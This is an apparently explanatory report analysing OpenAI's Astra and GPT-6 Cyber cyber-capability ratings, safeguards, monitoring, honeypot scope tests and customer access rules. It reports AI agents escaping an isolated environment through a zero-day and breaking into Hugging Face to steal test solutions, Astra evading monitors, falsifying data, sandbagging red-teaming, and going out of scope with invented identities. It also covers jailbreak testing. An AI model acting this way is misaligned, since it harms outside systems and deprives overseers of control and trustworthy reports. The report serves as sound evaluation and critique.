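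### Whether Astra meets the exploit condition

The system card for Astra doesn't specify which of the two conditions the model met. Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns the exploit condition, and the best of it comes from two long experiments that OpenAI ran on a widely used browser and a widely used operating system kernel.

Astra received a goal, the target's source code, and common research tools such as debuggers. It could use the web and run up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that worked on parts of the problem. OpenAI's security experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but they couldn't give Astra ideas or influence what it investigated. In most AI-assisted research, by contrast, a person points the model at a promising part of the code and stops it from wasting days on a bad idea.

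After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts noticed that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to root within 12 hours.

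OpenAI's two accounts of the kernel experiment differ slightly. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several vulnerabilities into one chain. According to the more detailed system card, Astra found several vulnerabilities but used one to complete its exploit. The difference doesn't affect the rating, because Astra produced a working exploit in both accounts.

These experiments satisfy most of the condition. The flaws were previously unknown, the exploits worked, and the final targets had their defences on. People intervened very little, though someone did have to spot the incomplete browser and send Astra back to work. "All severity levels" is hard to test literally, but an exploit chain that takes over the computer from a browser is about as severe as a browser attack gets. A model that can write one can presumably exploit less severe flaws too.

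Two systems are not "many", but OpenAI's other tests add breadth, mostly on easier targets. Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 challenges, covers runtimes (which execute programs), parsers (which read files) and proxies that control what leaves a network, all similar to software OpenAI uses in its own systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But this software is only the first layer of protection, which OpenAI in practice surrounds with containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines.

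Astra also found two zero-days in V8 while working on OpenAI's port of ExploitBench, which contains 20 recently disclosed flaws. It used both in its exploits, though the test only required it to exploit known flaws.

Astra's perfect score on the original ExploitBench is much less useful. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead got its code to run by exploiting a V8 flaw it remembered from a later year. OpenAI believes the scores may be inflated. Remembering old flaws helps a real attacker facing unpatched software, but it doesn't demonstrate skill with zero-days.

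Irregular's results count against the rating, because neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber beat a fully hardened target in its tests. (Riley attributes those targets to OpenAI's own challenge set, but they belong to Irregular.)

Irregular's results may differ from the browser experiment because Irregular uses a stricter definition of "fully hardened", or because Astra had more time and more subagents in OpenAI's laboratory. A failure is also weaker evidence than a success when the threshold concerns what a model can do, which is why OpenAI treats its test results as a lower limit on Astra's ability. But if Astra could routinely beat hardened systems, Irregular would probably have seen it do so at least once in 226 challenges. The failures therefore do little to undermine OpenAI's two successes, but they do cast doubt on whether Astra can beat "many" hardened systems.

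GPT-6 Cyber's own record has the same weakness. Its 948 root exploits were all for Linux, and finding the 81 Firefox flaws didn't require it to write a working exploit for any of them. There is excellent evidence of how many flaws these models can find and exploit, but less evidence of how many well-defended systems they can break into.

### Whether it meets the attack condition

OpenAI's own tests barely cover whole attacks. When it rated Astra in September, its best evidence about whole attacks was Astra's success on Irregular's long scenarios.

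The UK's AI Security Institute published much better evidence on December 1. It reported that the Astra models had succeeded against its hardest simulated network and wrote that the result supported the Critical rating for both. The models had to devise their own route and did original security research on the way, which fits the requirement for a novel strategy better than any result OpenAI published in September.

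The setup error and the lack of active defenders leave some doubt about whether the network counts as hardened. A strict reader could argue that nobody has yet shown an attack from the intended starting point against an actively defended network.

Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, and the evidence that Astra meets both is good but not conclusive. OpenAI was right to apply the rating. A premature rating would cause some delay and more refusals for legitimate researchers, but if OpenAI had waited until no doubt remained, it would have developed and sold a model with these abilities under safeguards designed for a weaker one. GPT-6 Cyber's rating relies heavily on Astra's because no government is known to have tested GPT-6 Cyber, but inferring the rating is reasonable with Astra's abilities as a starting point.

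### What the rating requires

Under its original December 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model on a four-step scale before and after applying safeguards. The second score determined what OpenAI could do with the model. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this system with two capability thresholds and a separate judgement about safeguards.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
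| Basis for decisions | The risk that remains after safeguards | The model's capability, then whether its safeguards suffice |
| Release | Only if the remaining risk is Medium or lower | Allowed at High or Critical if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if the remaining risk is High or lower | At Critical, requires sufficient safeguards during development too; OpenAI must halt until it has specified them |

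The old rules let OpenAI release a model with Critical abilities if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to Medium. They defined Medium for each kind of danger, so an outsider could at least argue about whether a model was above or below it, whereas "sufficiently minimise" has no defined scale.

GPT-6 Cyber probably could not have scored Medium under the 2023 rules, because its safeguards deliberately leave approved customers able to write exploits with it. OpenAI would have had to argue that choosing those customers carefully was enough to lower the score. The revised rules let the model keep this dangerous ability as long as OpenAI judges the safeguards to be good enough.

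The revised rules also explicitly require sufficient safeguards for a Critical model while OpenAI is still developing it, whereas a High model needs them only before release. This is the practical difference between the two ratings. Requiring safeguards during development is sensible because no control on customers could have stopped the July break-in, in which the agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment.

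For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, restricted who could use them, and introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. Even after a model passes, access is limited at first. In August, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and all its cyber models, so the rules also covered the development of GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI also monitors every internal use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

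Up to an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That is less than the five hours Astra's successor needed for its fastest attack on the UK institute's network, but a model that already has access to something valuable can do a lot of damage in an hour. The monitoring can limit an incident, but preventing one depends on how well the test environments are isolated and how the model itself behaves.

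### Who decides, and on what proof

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. For Astra, the group worked from an internal Safeguards Report. The system card includes a public summary of that report, which omits details that OpenAI thinks would help attackers.

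OpenAI begins the summary by considering both malicious users and the possibility that the model attacks something without being asked. It then considers three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself across a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs. It looks at whole campaigns because a careful attacker can divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts.

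Much of the evidence that the safeguards work concerns jailbreaks, messages designed to trick a model into doing something it should refuse. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the messages came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so memorisation doesn't fully explain the improvement.

A failure rate of 8.5% is still high for somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be

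1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and this test measures only the model, without the filters that surround it in ordinary use. The calculation does show why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI tested the combined system by searching automatically for new jailbreaks. One part of the search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and the attacking programs could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outsiders can't see. The programs found new ways to get help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against those methods. Four private companies also tried to jailbreak the system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

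This substantial effort is good evidence that casual attackers will struggle, but weaker evidence that patient, well-funded attackers will, since OpenAI's own search succeeded before the fixes. OpenAI expects that jailbreaks affecting many kinds of request will probably always exist for models like these, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It doesn't publish an estimate of the remaining risk or a level that would have stopped the release.

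Little of the evidence about refusals applies to GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI trained it to accept many of the requests that Astra declines. Its safety depends more on how OpenAI chooses and monitors customers, and on whether the model stays within its authorized scope.

### The company as its own examiner

OpenAI warned in August that a model might be dangerous, confirmed it on September 1 and began releasing the model on September 3. To a sceptic, OpenAI appears to have set its own safety standard, judged its own model against it and then ignored the result.

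OpenAI says "Critical" describes what a model can do, not the risk of releasing it. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs, and the company can release the model once they are in place. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to build these safeguards, and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It also argues that defenders should have such models so they can find and fix flaws before attackers get to them.

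The distinction between ability and risk is sound. A bank vault full of cash isn't a reason to close the bank. The delay was also real, and self-interest doesn't explain the capability rating very well, because a company in a hurry to release a model has good reason to call it merely High. (A Critical rating is also good advertising for a security product, so the incentive isn't all in one direction.)

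Self-assessment is a bigger problem for the safeguards. Outsiders can check whether a model can break into a network, as the UK institute did, but they can't check whether the safeguards are sufficient without the full report or a definition of "sufficient". The four companies that looked for jailbreaks judged their findings by OpenAI's criteria, and OpenAI's leadership, which has products to sell, made the final decision.

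One of the safeguards has also become less reliable as the models have improved. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Astra can control what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including in simulated sabotage. The UK institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but didn't test whether it could do so in practice. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* describes Astra as more capable and better behaved than its predecessor, but harder to monitor under some conditions.

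OpenAI replies that the model evaded the monitors mainly when instructed to, and that in its alignment tests Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. It also found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside ordinary text. These are fair points about how the model usually behaves, but monitoring is needed for when the model misbehaves, and a monitor that works best on a cooperative model gives less protection then.

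OpenAI can also change the framework. In August it said it would revise it to cover safeguards throughout training and release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, groups these safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests before internal use, and protections against misuse after release. It is unclear whether a revised framework had taken effect by early December.

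A Critical rating has delayed a release so far, but none is publicly known to have prevented one. Fortune reports that OpenAI did deactivate an unreleased model, but only after it had played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face.

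## Training and testing the model to stay within authorized scope

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were supposed to write exploits for the flaws in ExploitGym, but stealing the solutions was another way to get a good score. A model built to break into systems has to be better at recognizing which systems it is allowed to attack, even when attacking others would help it complete a task, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its authorized scope and tested whether it does.

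### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents started in an isolated environment without direct internet access. They could install software packages only through an internal server that fetched and stored them. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents used a lot of computing power looking for a way out and found a zero-day in that server's software. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the ExploitGym solutions, got into its servers with stolen credentials and further zero-days, and took test solutions from its database.

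The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. All of them ran with reduced refusals and without the filters that screen customers' requests, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full capabilities. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team noticed the unusual activity on its side.

The agents also used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read what was in the other two. When OpenAI reviewed other evaluations, it found that agents had got into a few more accounts this way, but it found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

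OpenAI concluded that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. This explanation fits the evidence, since the agents searched for the solutions and took them, but it isn't very reassuring because penetration testers routinely give models narrow goals. In response, OpenAI promised stronger alignment, better protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests. It also arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

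Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged in 2026 that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over such cases.

Sol also went outside its authorized scope during a test by the UK's AISI. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI reports 19 known events in which agents went outside the permitted networks. Two involved Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. A list of forbidden systems can't cover the whole internet, so an agent also needs some sense of what its client would object to.

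### What OpenAI trained for

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to permitted targets, obey limits on its actions and report its results accurately. A human tester hired to break into the university's shared computer, for example, may not attack the payroll server beside it, even if the tester comes across its password. On the shared computer, the university might let the tester prove that a student can gain administrator rights but forbid reading students' files or restarting the machine during exams. If the attack hasn't worked after a week, the tester has to say so and not present an untested idea as a confirmed flaw.

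In August, OpenAI promised to prioritise alignment training in its next Daybreak releases, according to The Next Web. It made the promise when it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber was the next cyber model. Astra had already received some of the relevant training. OpenAI gave it a large and varied set of examples of how its principles apply in practice, including what common sense looks like when a model works as an agent. OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorized actions that came up in other training tasks.

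Astra's results therefore give an idea of what GPT-6 Cyber inherited. OpenAI compared it with Sol in several tests of whether a model respects limits:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
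| Severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did much better than Sol, but it still tried to get past a warning or access error in about one run in five. OpenAI points out that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. The result matters more for a cyber model, because customers use it to get past some barriers and expect it to stop at others. OpenAI can't train it to respect every barrier, because a model that stopped at every login page would be useless for penetration testing.

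The evidence on whether the models report accurately is mixed. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task in which honest data could lead to an outcome the models might dislike. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But when questioned afterward, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or held back a correction.

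Astra also quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). For a security team, this could be worse than an open refusal, because if the model stops trying and reports that it found nothing, the university will believe its computer is safe. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Cyber does the same.

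### How the honeypot test works

OpenAI developed its honeypot test after the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives the model a hard target it may attack and an easy one it may not, and measures how often it attacks the forbidden one.

OpenAI starts with some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, which even its best models almost never solve. The model has to exploit the assigned program and retrieve a flag, as in Irregular's challenges. OpenAI then hides a second flag outside that program, in part of the software surrounding the test.

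One hiding place is an imitation of an internal package server, the same kind of system that the agents exploited to escape in July. A flaw in its permission checks lets an ordinary user become an administrator, read confidential test material and steal the flag. Exploiting this flaw takes about as much work as solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems. That is enough work that a model is unlikely to do it by accident, but much less than the assigned problem requires.

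The model then works on its assignment without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and nothing blocks its access to the forbidden server. OpenAI believes a well-aligned model should know not to attack that server, however many times its legitimate attempts have failed. In the university example, the tester can't get into the shared computer but notices that the IT office keeps a copy of the flag on its own badly protected server. An honest tester leaves that server alone and reports that the attack failed.

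Finally, OpenAI checks whether the model made a serious attempt on the honeypot, successful or not. In a rerun published on September 22, Sol attacked the honeypot in 59.6% of runs, got its flag in 53.0%, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3%.

Astra never attacked the honeypot, although the honeypot was the easier target and Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. It solved that problem about four times as often as Sol did, which suggests that it was still making an effort. This matters because Astra has a record of quietly holding back, so it could have avoided the honeypot only because it had stopped trying.

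### The results for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI reports how often the models attacked the forbidden services with and without the safety instructions it uses in deployment:

| Model | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | – |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | – |

The rate fell by a factor of about 79 between the two cyber models (5.51 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 79). As with the gains on ExploitGym, most of this improvement probably comes from the base model, Astra. Astra already scored 0%, so GPT-6 Cyber's further training could not improve on it. That training seems to have preserved almost all of Astra's restraint while making the model more willing to carry out attacks.

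The 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber is far below the figures for Sol, the model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI first reported 55.4% for Sol, then 59.6% after slightly updating the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a third figure, 48%, from OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. It would be surprising if training Sol to refuse fewer attacks had made it ten times less likely to attack the wrong target.

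OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6-Cyber better to stay within scope, but it seems more likely that the November test used different tasks or settings. If so, the 5.51% and 0.07% figures can be compared with each other but not with the September figures. Anyone describing a fall from 59.6% to 0.07% would probably be combining results from two different tests.

### What one attack in 1,400 runs can show

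It is unclear how many runs OpenAI used, but the rounded percentages imply at least about 1,330. A rate that rounds to 0.07% lies between 0.065% and 0.075%, so if GPT-6 Cyber attacked the honeypot once, there were between about 1,330 and 1,540 runs. Two attacks would imply about twice as many runs, and seven would imply around 10,000.

The simplest possibility is that GPT-6 Cyber made one attack in roughly 1,400 runs, in which case GPT-5.6-Cyber would have made about 77 in the same number. A second attack by GPT-6 Cyber would have cut the factor of 79 to about 39. With 77 attacks against one, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio starts at about 13. The improvement is real even at the low end, but 79 is much more precise than the evidence supports.

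The zeros need similar care. If the true chance of an attack is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no attacks in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest *p* that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, makes this probability 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. For 1,400 runs it is

3 / 1,400 ≈ 0.21%,

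or about one attack in 470 runs. Astra's 0% therefore rules out frequent attacks, but not a rate three times as high as the 0.07% measured for GPT-6 Cyber.

The same problem affects the 0% that GPT-6 Cyber scored with the safety instructions. If the instructions made no difference and the true rate stayed at 0.07%, 1,400 runs would produce no attacks about 37% of the time. OpenAI would need nearly 4,300 runs without an attack to rule out a rate of 0.07%.

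These calculations also assume that every run is independent, which can't be quite right. ExploitGym has 898 tasks and the honeypot test uses only some of the hardest, so 1,400 runs must include many repeats. OpenAI's September version had only two planted services. Repeated runs against the same two services are weaker evidence of a model's general behaviour than runs against different ones, so the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives.

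Better evidence that clear instructions help comes from a different test, run on Astra. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated cyber challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The difference is far too large to be chance. Security teams would be wise to state the limits of an assignment even if the model is supposed to infer them.

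### The undescribed 0.07%

OpenAI has declined to describe what GPT-6 Cyber did in the 0.07% of runs. With so few cases, a description would be more informative than the rate. The model might have started probing the forbidden server and given up, or it might have taken over the server, stolen the flag and presented it as an honest solution.

GPT-6 Cyber might not have attacked at all. When OpenAI ran the honeypot test on Astra with longer time limits, OpenAI flagged one run as an attack, then found on manual review that the flag was a mistake. If only one GPT-6 Cyber run was flagged and that flag was also a mistake, the model's true attack rate would be 0%.

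OpenAI may worry about helping attackers, as it does with its Safeguards Report, but briefly describing how serious the cases were wouldn't help them much. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI described several severe lapses in a sentence or two each. In one, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. With a similar sentence about GPT-6 Cyber, customers would know what kind of mistake to watch for.

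### Why the rate doesn't carry over to real work

The 0.07% result from the honeypot test can't be used as the chance that GPT-6 Cyber will attack the wrong system on a customer's assignment, and it could greatly overstate that risk. OpenAI designed the test to tempt the model. It picked problems that the model would almost certainly fail, put an easier route to success within reach and removed the usual safeguards. Most real assignments are less frustrating and have more protections.

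The test could also understate the risk of the model straying out of scope. A real company network may have hundreds of systems besides the permitted target, with different owners and no clear labels showing which are off limits. The customer's instructions may be vague. The model may also stray in ways unrelated to stealing a flag, such as reading private files on a machine it has permission to enter.

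In OpenAI's results for its general models, Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of the September runs, but OpenAI's monitor flagged it for severe misbehaviour in only 73 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Astra never attacked the honeypot, yet the monitor flagged it in 34 of the same tasks. The two tests count different kinds of misbehaviour, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, using the honeypot rate to predict misbehaviour in coding would have greatly overestimated it for Sol and underestimated it for Astra.

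AISI's test raises a similar concern and is closer to cybersecurity. Astra's 12% out-of-scope rate there included writing malicious code as a contribution to an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. The test was a simulation in which other AI models produced the responses, so nobody was harmed. Socket criticised OpenAI for leaving such independent findings out of its launch announcement for Astra, which did include the 0% honeypot result. OpenAI published the findings in the system card and warned there that a zero on the honeypot doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. That warning is sound, but people who read only the announcement would have got a rosier picture.

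Staying within scope is also harder on long assignments because the scope can change partway through. During a penetration test that lasts for weeks, for example, someone could change the agent's permissions explicitly, or the agent could have to infer a change from records and context. OpenAI tested both situations with dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra. In one test, each agent worked through a series of related tasks in the same environment and often had to infer that its permissions had changed. The rate of moderate scope violations was 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. In a separate test, the agents responded correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed their permissions.

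An automated system may use many agents on a single project, as OpenAI's Linux pipeline did, so the number of runs also matters. If each of 1,000 runs had an independent 0.07% chance of attacking a forbidden system, the chance of at least one attack would be about 50%. This isn't a forecast, for the reasons above, but a customer who runs the model at this scale can't treat 0.07% as zero.

### Whether the models know they are being tested

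A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work. This evaluation awareness is the most serious reason to doubt the low honeypot rates. Apollo Research found that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed such awareness in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

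OpenAI had an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the tested models' reasoning and mark passages about how someone might be grading or monitoring them. OpenAI found significantly more of this reasoning in the honeypot test than in simulated everyday coding. In these passages, Astra seemed to reason mostly about whether the assigned problem was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built.

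This helps OpenAI's case somewhat. A model can suspect that a problem is impossible without noticing the honeypot beside it, and Sol still attacked more than half the time despite its reasoning about the honeypot. But a model that thinks the problem is impossible may decide that it is really being tested on how it behaves when it fails, and act accordingly. A monitor can catch this only if the model writes it down, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does.

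OpenAI's other reply comes from the simulated coding tasks. When it left out every task in which either model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so the improvement doesn't depend on the cases where Astra openly recognised a test. This is good evidence about ordinary coding, but it doesn't settle whether the improvement holds for attacks, where a capture-the-flag puzzle looks much more like a test.

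Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack a real system that it wrongly believes is fake. AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of scope. Cyber models are especially prone to this mistake because so much of their training and testing uses practice systems. Customers should therefore want a model that stays within scope whether or not it thinks the target is real.

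### How close the test is to the training

On September 9, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to say that it had not built training environments with honeypots to target the honeypot test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. Its training did penalise cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and the test was meant to check whether the model would also avoid such behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

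If so, Astra's 0% is more impressive than it would be for a model trained on honeypots. But in the revised card, OpenAI states only that the honeypot test came after the Hugging Face incident, whereas it states that it built two of the other tests, on monitor refusals and on warnings, after Astra had finished training. Astra's training continued for some time after the incident, so researchers could have known what the honeypot test would look like while they were making decisions about the model.

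The assurance is also about Astra and doesn't automatically cover GPT-6 Cyber. The test was at least two months old when OpenAI released the cyber model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the test again for a smaller model in October. Even if no model trains on the test, a company that keeps consulting the results can end up choosing the versions that do well on it, so that scores improve faster than behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI could address this with a new scope test that uses different services and a different kind of temptation, preferably built by outsiders after the model is finished.

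### Why the specialised model might stray more

GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% is higher than Astra's 0%, and there are plausible reasons for a specialised model to go out of scope more often. OpenAI trains its cyber models to accept attack requests that its general models decline. Some of the caution that makes a general model refuse a legitimate attack may also keep it away from forbidden servers, so training the model to refuse less could weaken that restraint too. Security training also rewards persistence, which could lead a model to take an unauthorized route when it has no authorized ones left.

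Greater skill is a less likely explanation. The honeypot is about as hard as ExploitGym's easier problems, and Astra with reduced refusals solves 42.4% of the whole benchmark, so it could almost certainly have broken into the forbidden service in many runs if it had tried.

The difference may also be due to chance. If the two models were equally prone to attack and had the same number of runs, a single attack would have a 50% chance of being GPT-6 Cyber's. With seven attacks, the chance that all of them would be GPT-6 Cyber's is (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%, so if it made seven attacks in 10,000 runs and Astra made none in the same number, the difference would almost certainly be real. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the number of runs.

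Even if the two models are equally careful, GPT-6 Cyber has more opportunities to make mistakes. Astra refused every attack on remote servers in RemoteExploitBench, and refusing such attacks also keeps a model from attacking the wrong server. GPT-6 Cyber does carry out these attacks, so its customers depend on its judgement to avoid the wrong targets.

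## Who may use the model and under what controls

An organisation needs two approvals to use GPT-6 Cyber, one for Daybreak Red and a second for the model itself.

### What each level of access allows

OpenAI had these rules in place in late November:

| Access | Who can get it | General models | Cyber models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Standard safeguards | None | Secure programming, code review, patching, general defence |
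| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models; normally standard safeguards on Astra and the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models | None | Judging reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Reduced refusals on all of these, including Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |
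| Red with GPT-6 Cyber approval | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for the model | As for Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | As for Red |

Blue users generally get Astra with standard safeguards. The main exception is that Blue users whose organisation also has Red can get fewer refusals. Shao reports that OpenAI was extending early testing of Astra for defensive work to more Blue organisations and individual researchers, so the restriction may loosen.

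Individuals can't apply for Red at all, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions.

### From application to first request

Suppose the university hires a penetration-testing firm to attack its shared computer. The firm has to write exploits, so it applies for Red. Any employee can start the application from the firm's OpenAI account, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the API and Codex.

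OpenAI may ask a firm about its security skills, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. It checks identity and risk, and also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours the developer of a widely used browser over a small firm. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

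The firm also has to accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids attacks made without permission or beyond the permission given. The policy and the legal attestations that OpenAI requires make the firm answerable for what its staff do, but they won't stop a firm that is willing to lie.

Once the firm has Red, it can use GPT-5.6-Cyber while it waits for a decision on GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI then verifies the firm's security set-up. For API access, this includes an allowlist of the network addresses from which OpenAI will accept requests, so a stolen API key won't work from any other address.

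Hardware security keys are another protection against theft. They are small physical devices used to sign in, and the secret inside can't be copied, so a stolen password is no longer enough. OpenAI requires every individual with Blue access to have at least one and gave existing users until October 1 to comply. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Organisations go through a separate process, so this rule may not apply to the firm's twelve testers. However, CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials told reporters the model came with extra identity and account-security requirements.

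To use the API, the firm's administrator turns on Red for one project, a part of the account with its own keys, which may take 15 minutes to take effect. The tester's first request must then specify both the access tier and the model, because selecting Red doesn't select GPT-6 Cyber. In Codex, a tester who signs in through ChatGPT uses the firm's approved workspace and turns on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. The firm's other programming work therefore keeps the ordinary safeguards.

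The firm may attack the university's computer because the university has explicitly permitted it. It may not give the university's staff access to the model, resell access, or build the model into a service for clients. Companies that want to do that must apply to a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI helps them build the product and its safeguards.

OpenAI has published statements from some users of its earlier models. One is a customer endorsement on an OpenAI launch page from the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which had early access to the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The officer said that model had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

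### Watching for misuse

Approved customers may still have requests refused or blocked. According to OpenAI, the system around the model can stop a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. It may block a request that appears high-risk, offensive or abusive, or is too ambiguous to complete safely. Customers may also be blocked because they selected a standard model by mistake.

Those triggers are broad, and an honest penetration tester will set off some of them every day. If a block seems wrong, the firm can send OpenAI's support staff the request ID and a brief description. OpenAI asks customers not to include exploit targets or confidential data, so the staff may have little information for judging whether the block was correct.

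According to CyberScoop, GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests high-risk actions, and OpenAI has added monitoring for misalignment. This monitoring covers cases where the customer is honest but the model goes out of scope. For Codex, OpenAI recommends a mode called auto-review, which checks any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs and can block destructive ones. In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use this mode but didn't require it.

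OpenAI has a harder time monitoring customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. The penetration-testing firm has good reason to want this, because its prompts describe unfixed holes in clients' networks. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, so the firm would have to arrange it separately.

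OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's earlier safety systems for such customers judged each interaction separately, but some serious risks become visible only across several. For example, someone might ask in separate interactions which machines on a network hold the backups, how to get into the backup server, and how to delete old copies. A tester might have reason to ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a ransom attack, in which criminals destroy the backups first so that the victim has to pay.

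OpenAI built Private Safety Processing to find such patterns. The system sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that the system restricts OpenAI's staff from seeing the underlying content. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out in September. By November, any GPT-6 Cyber project with zero data retention had to have it.

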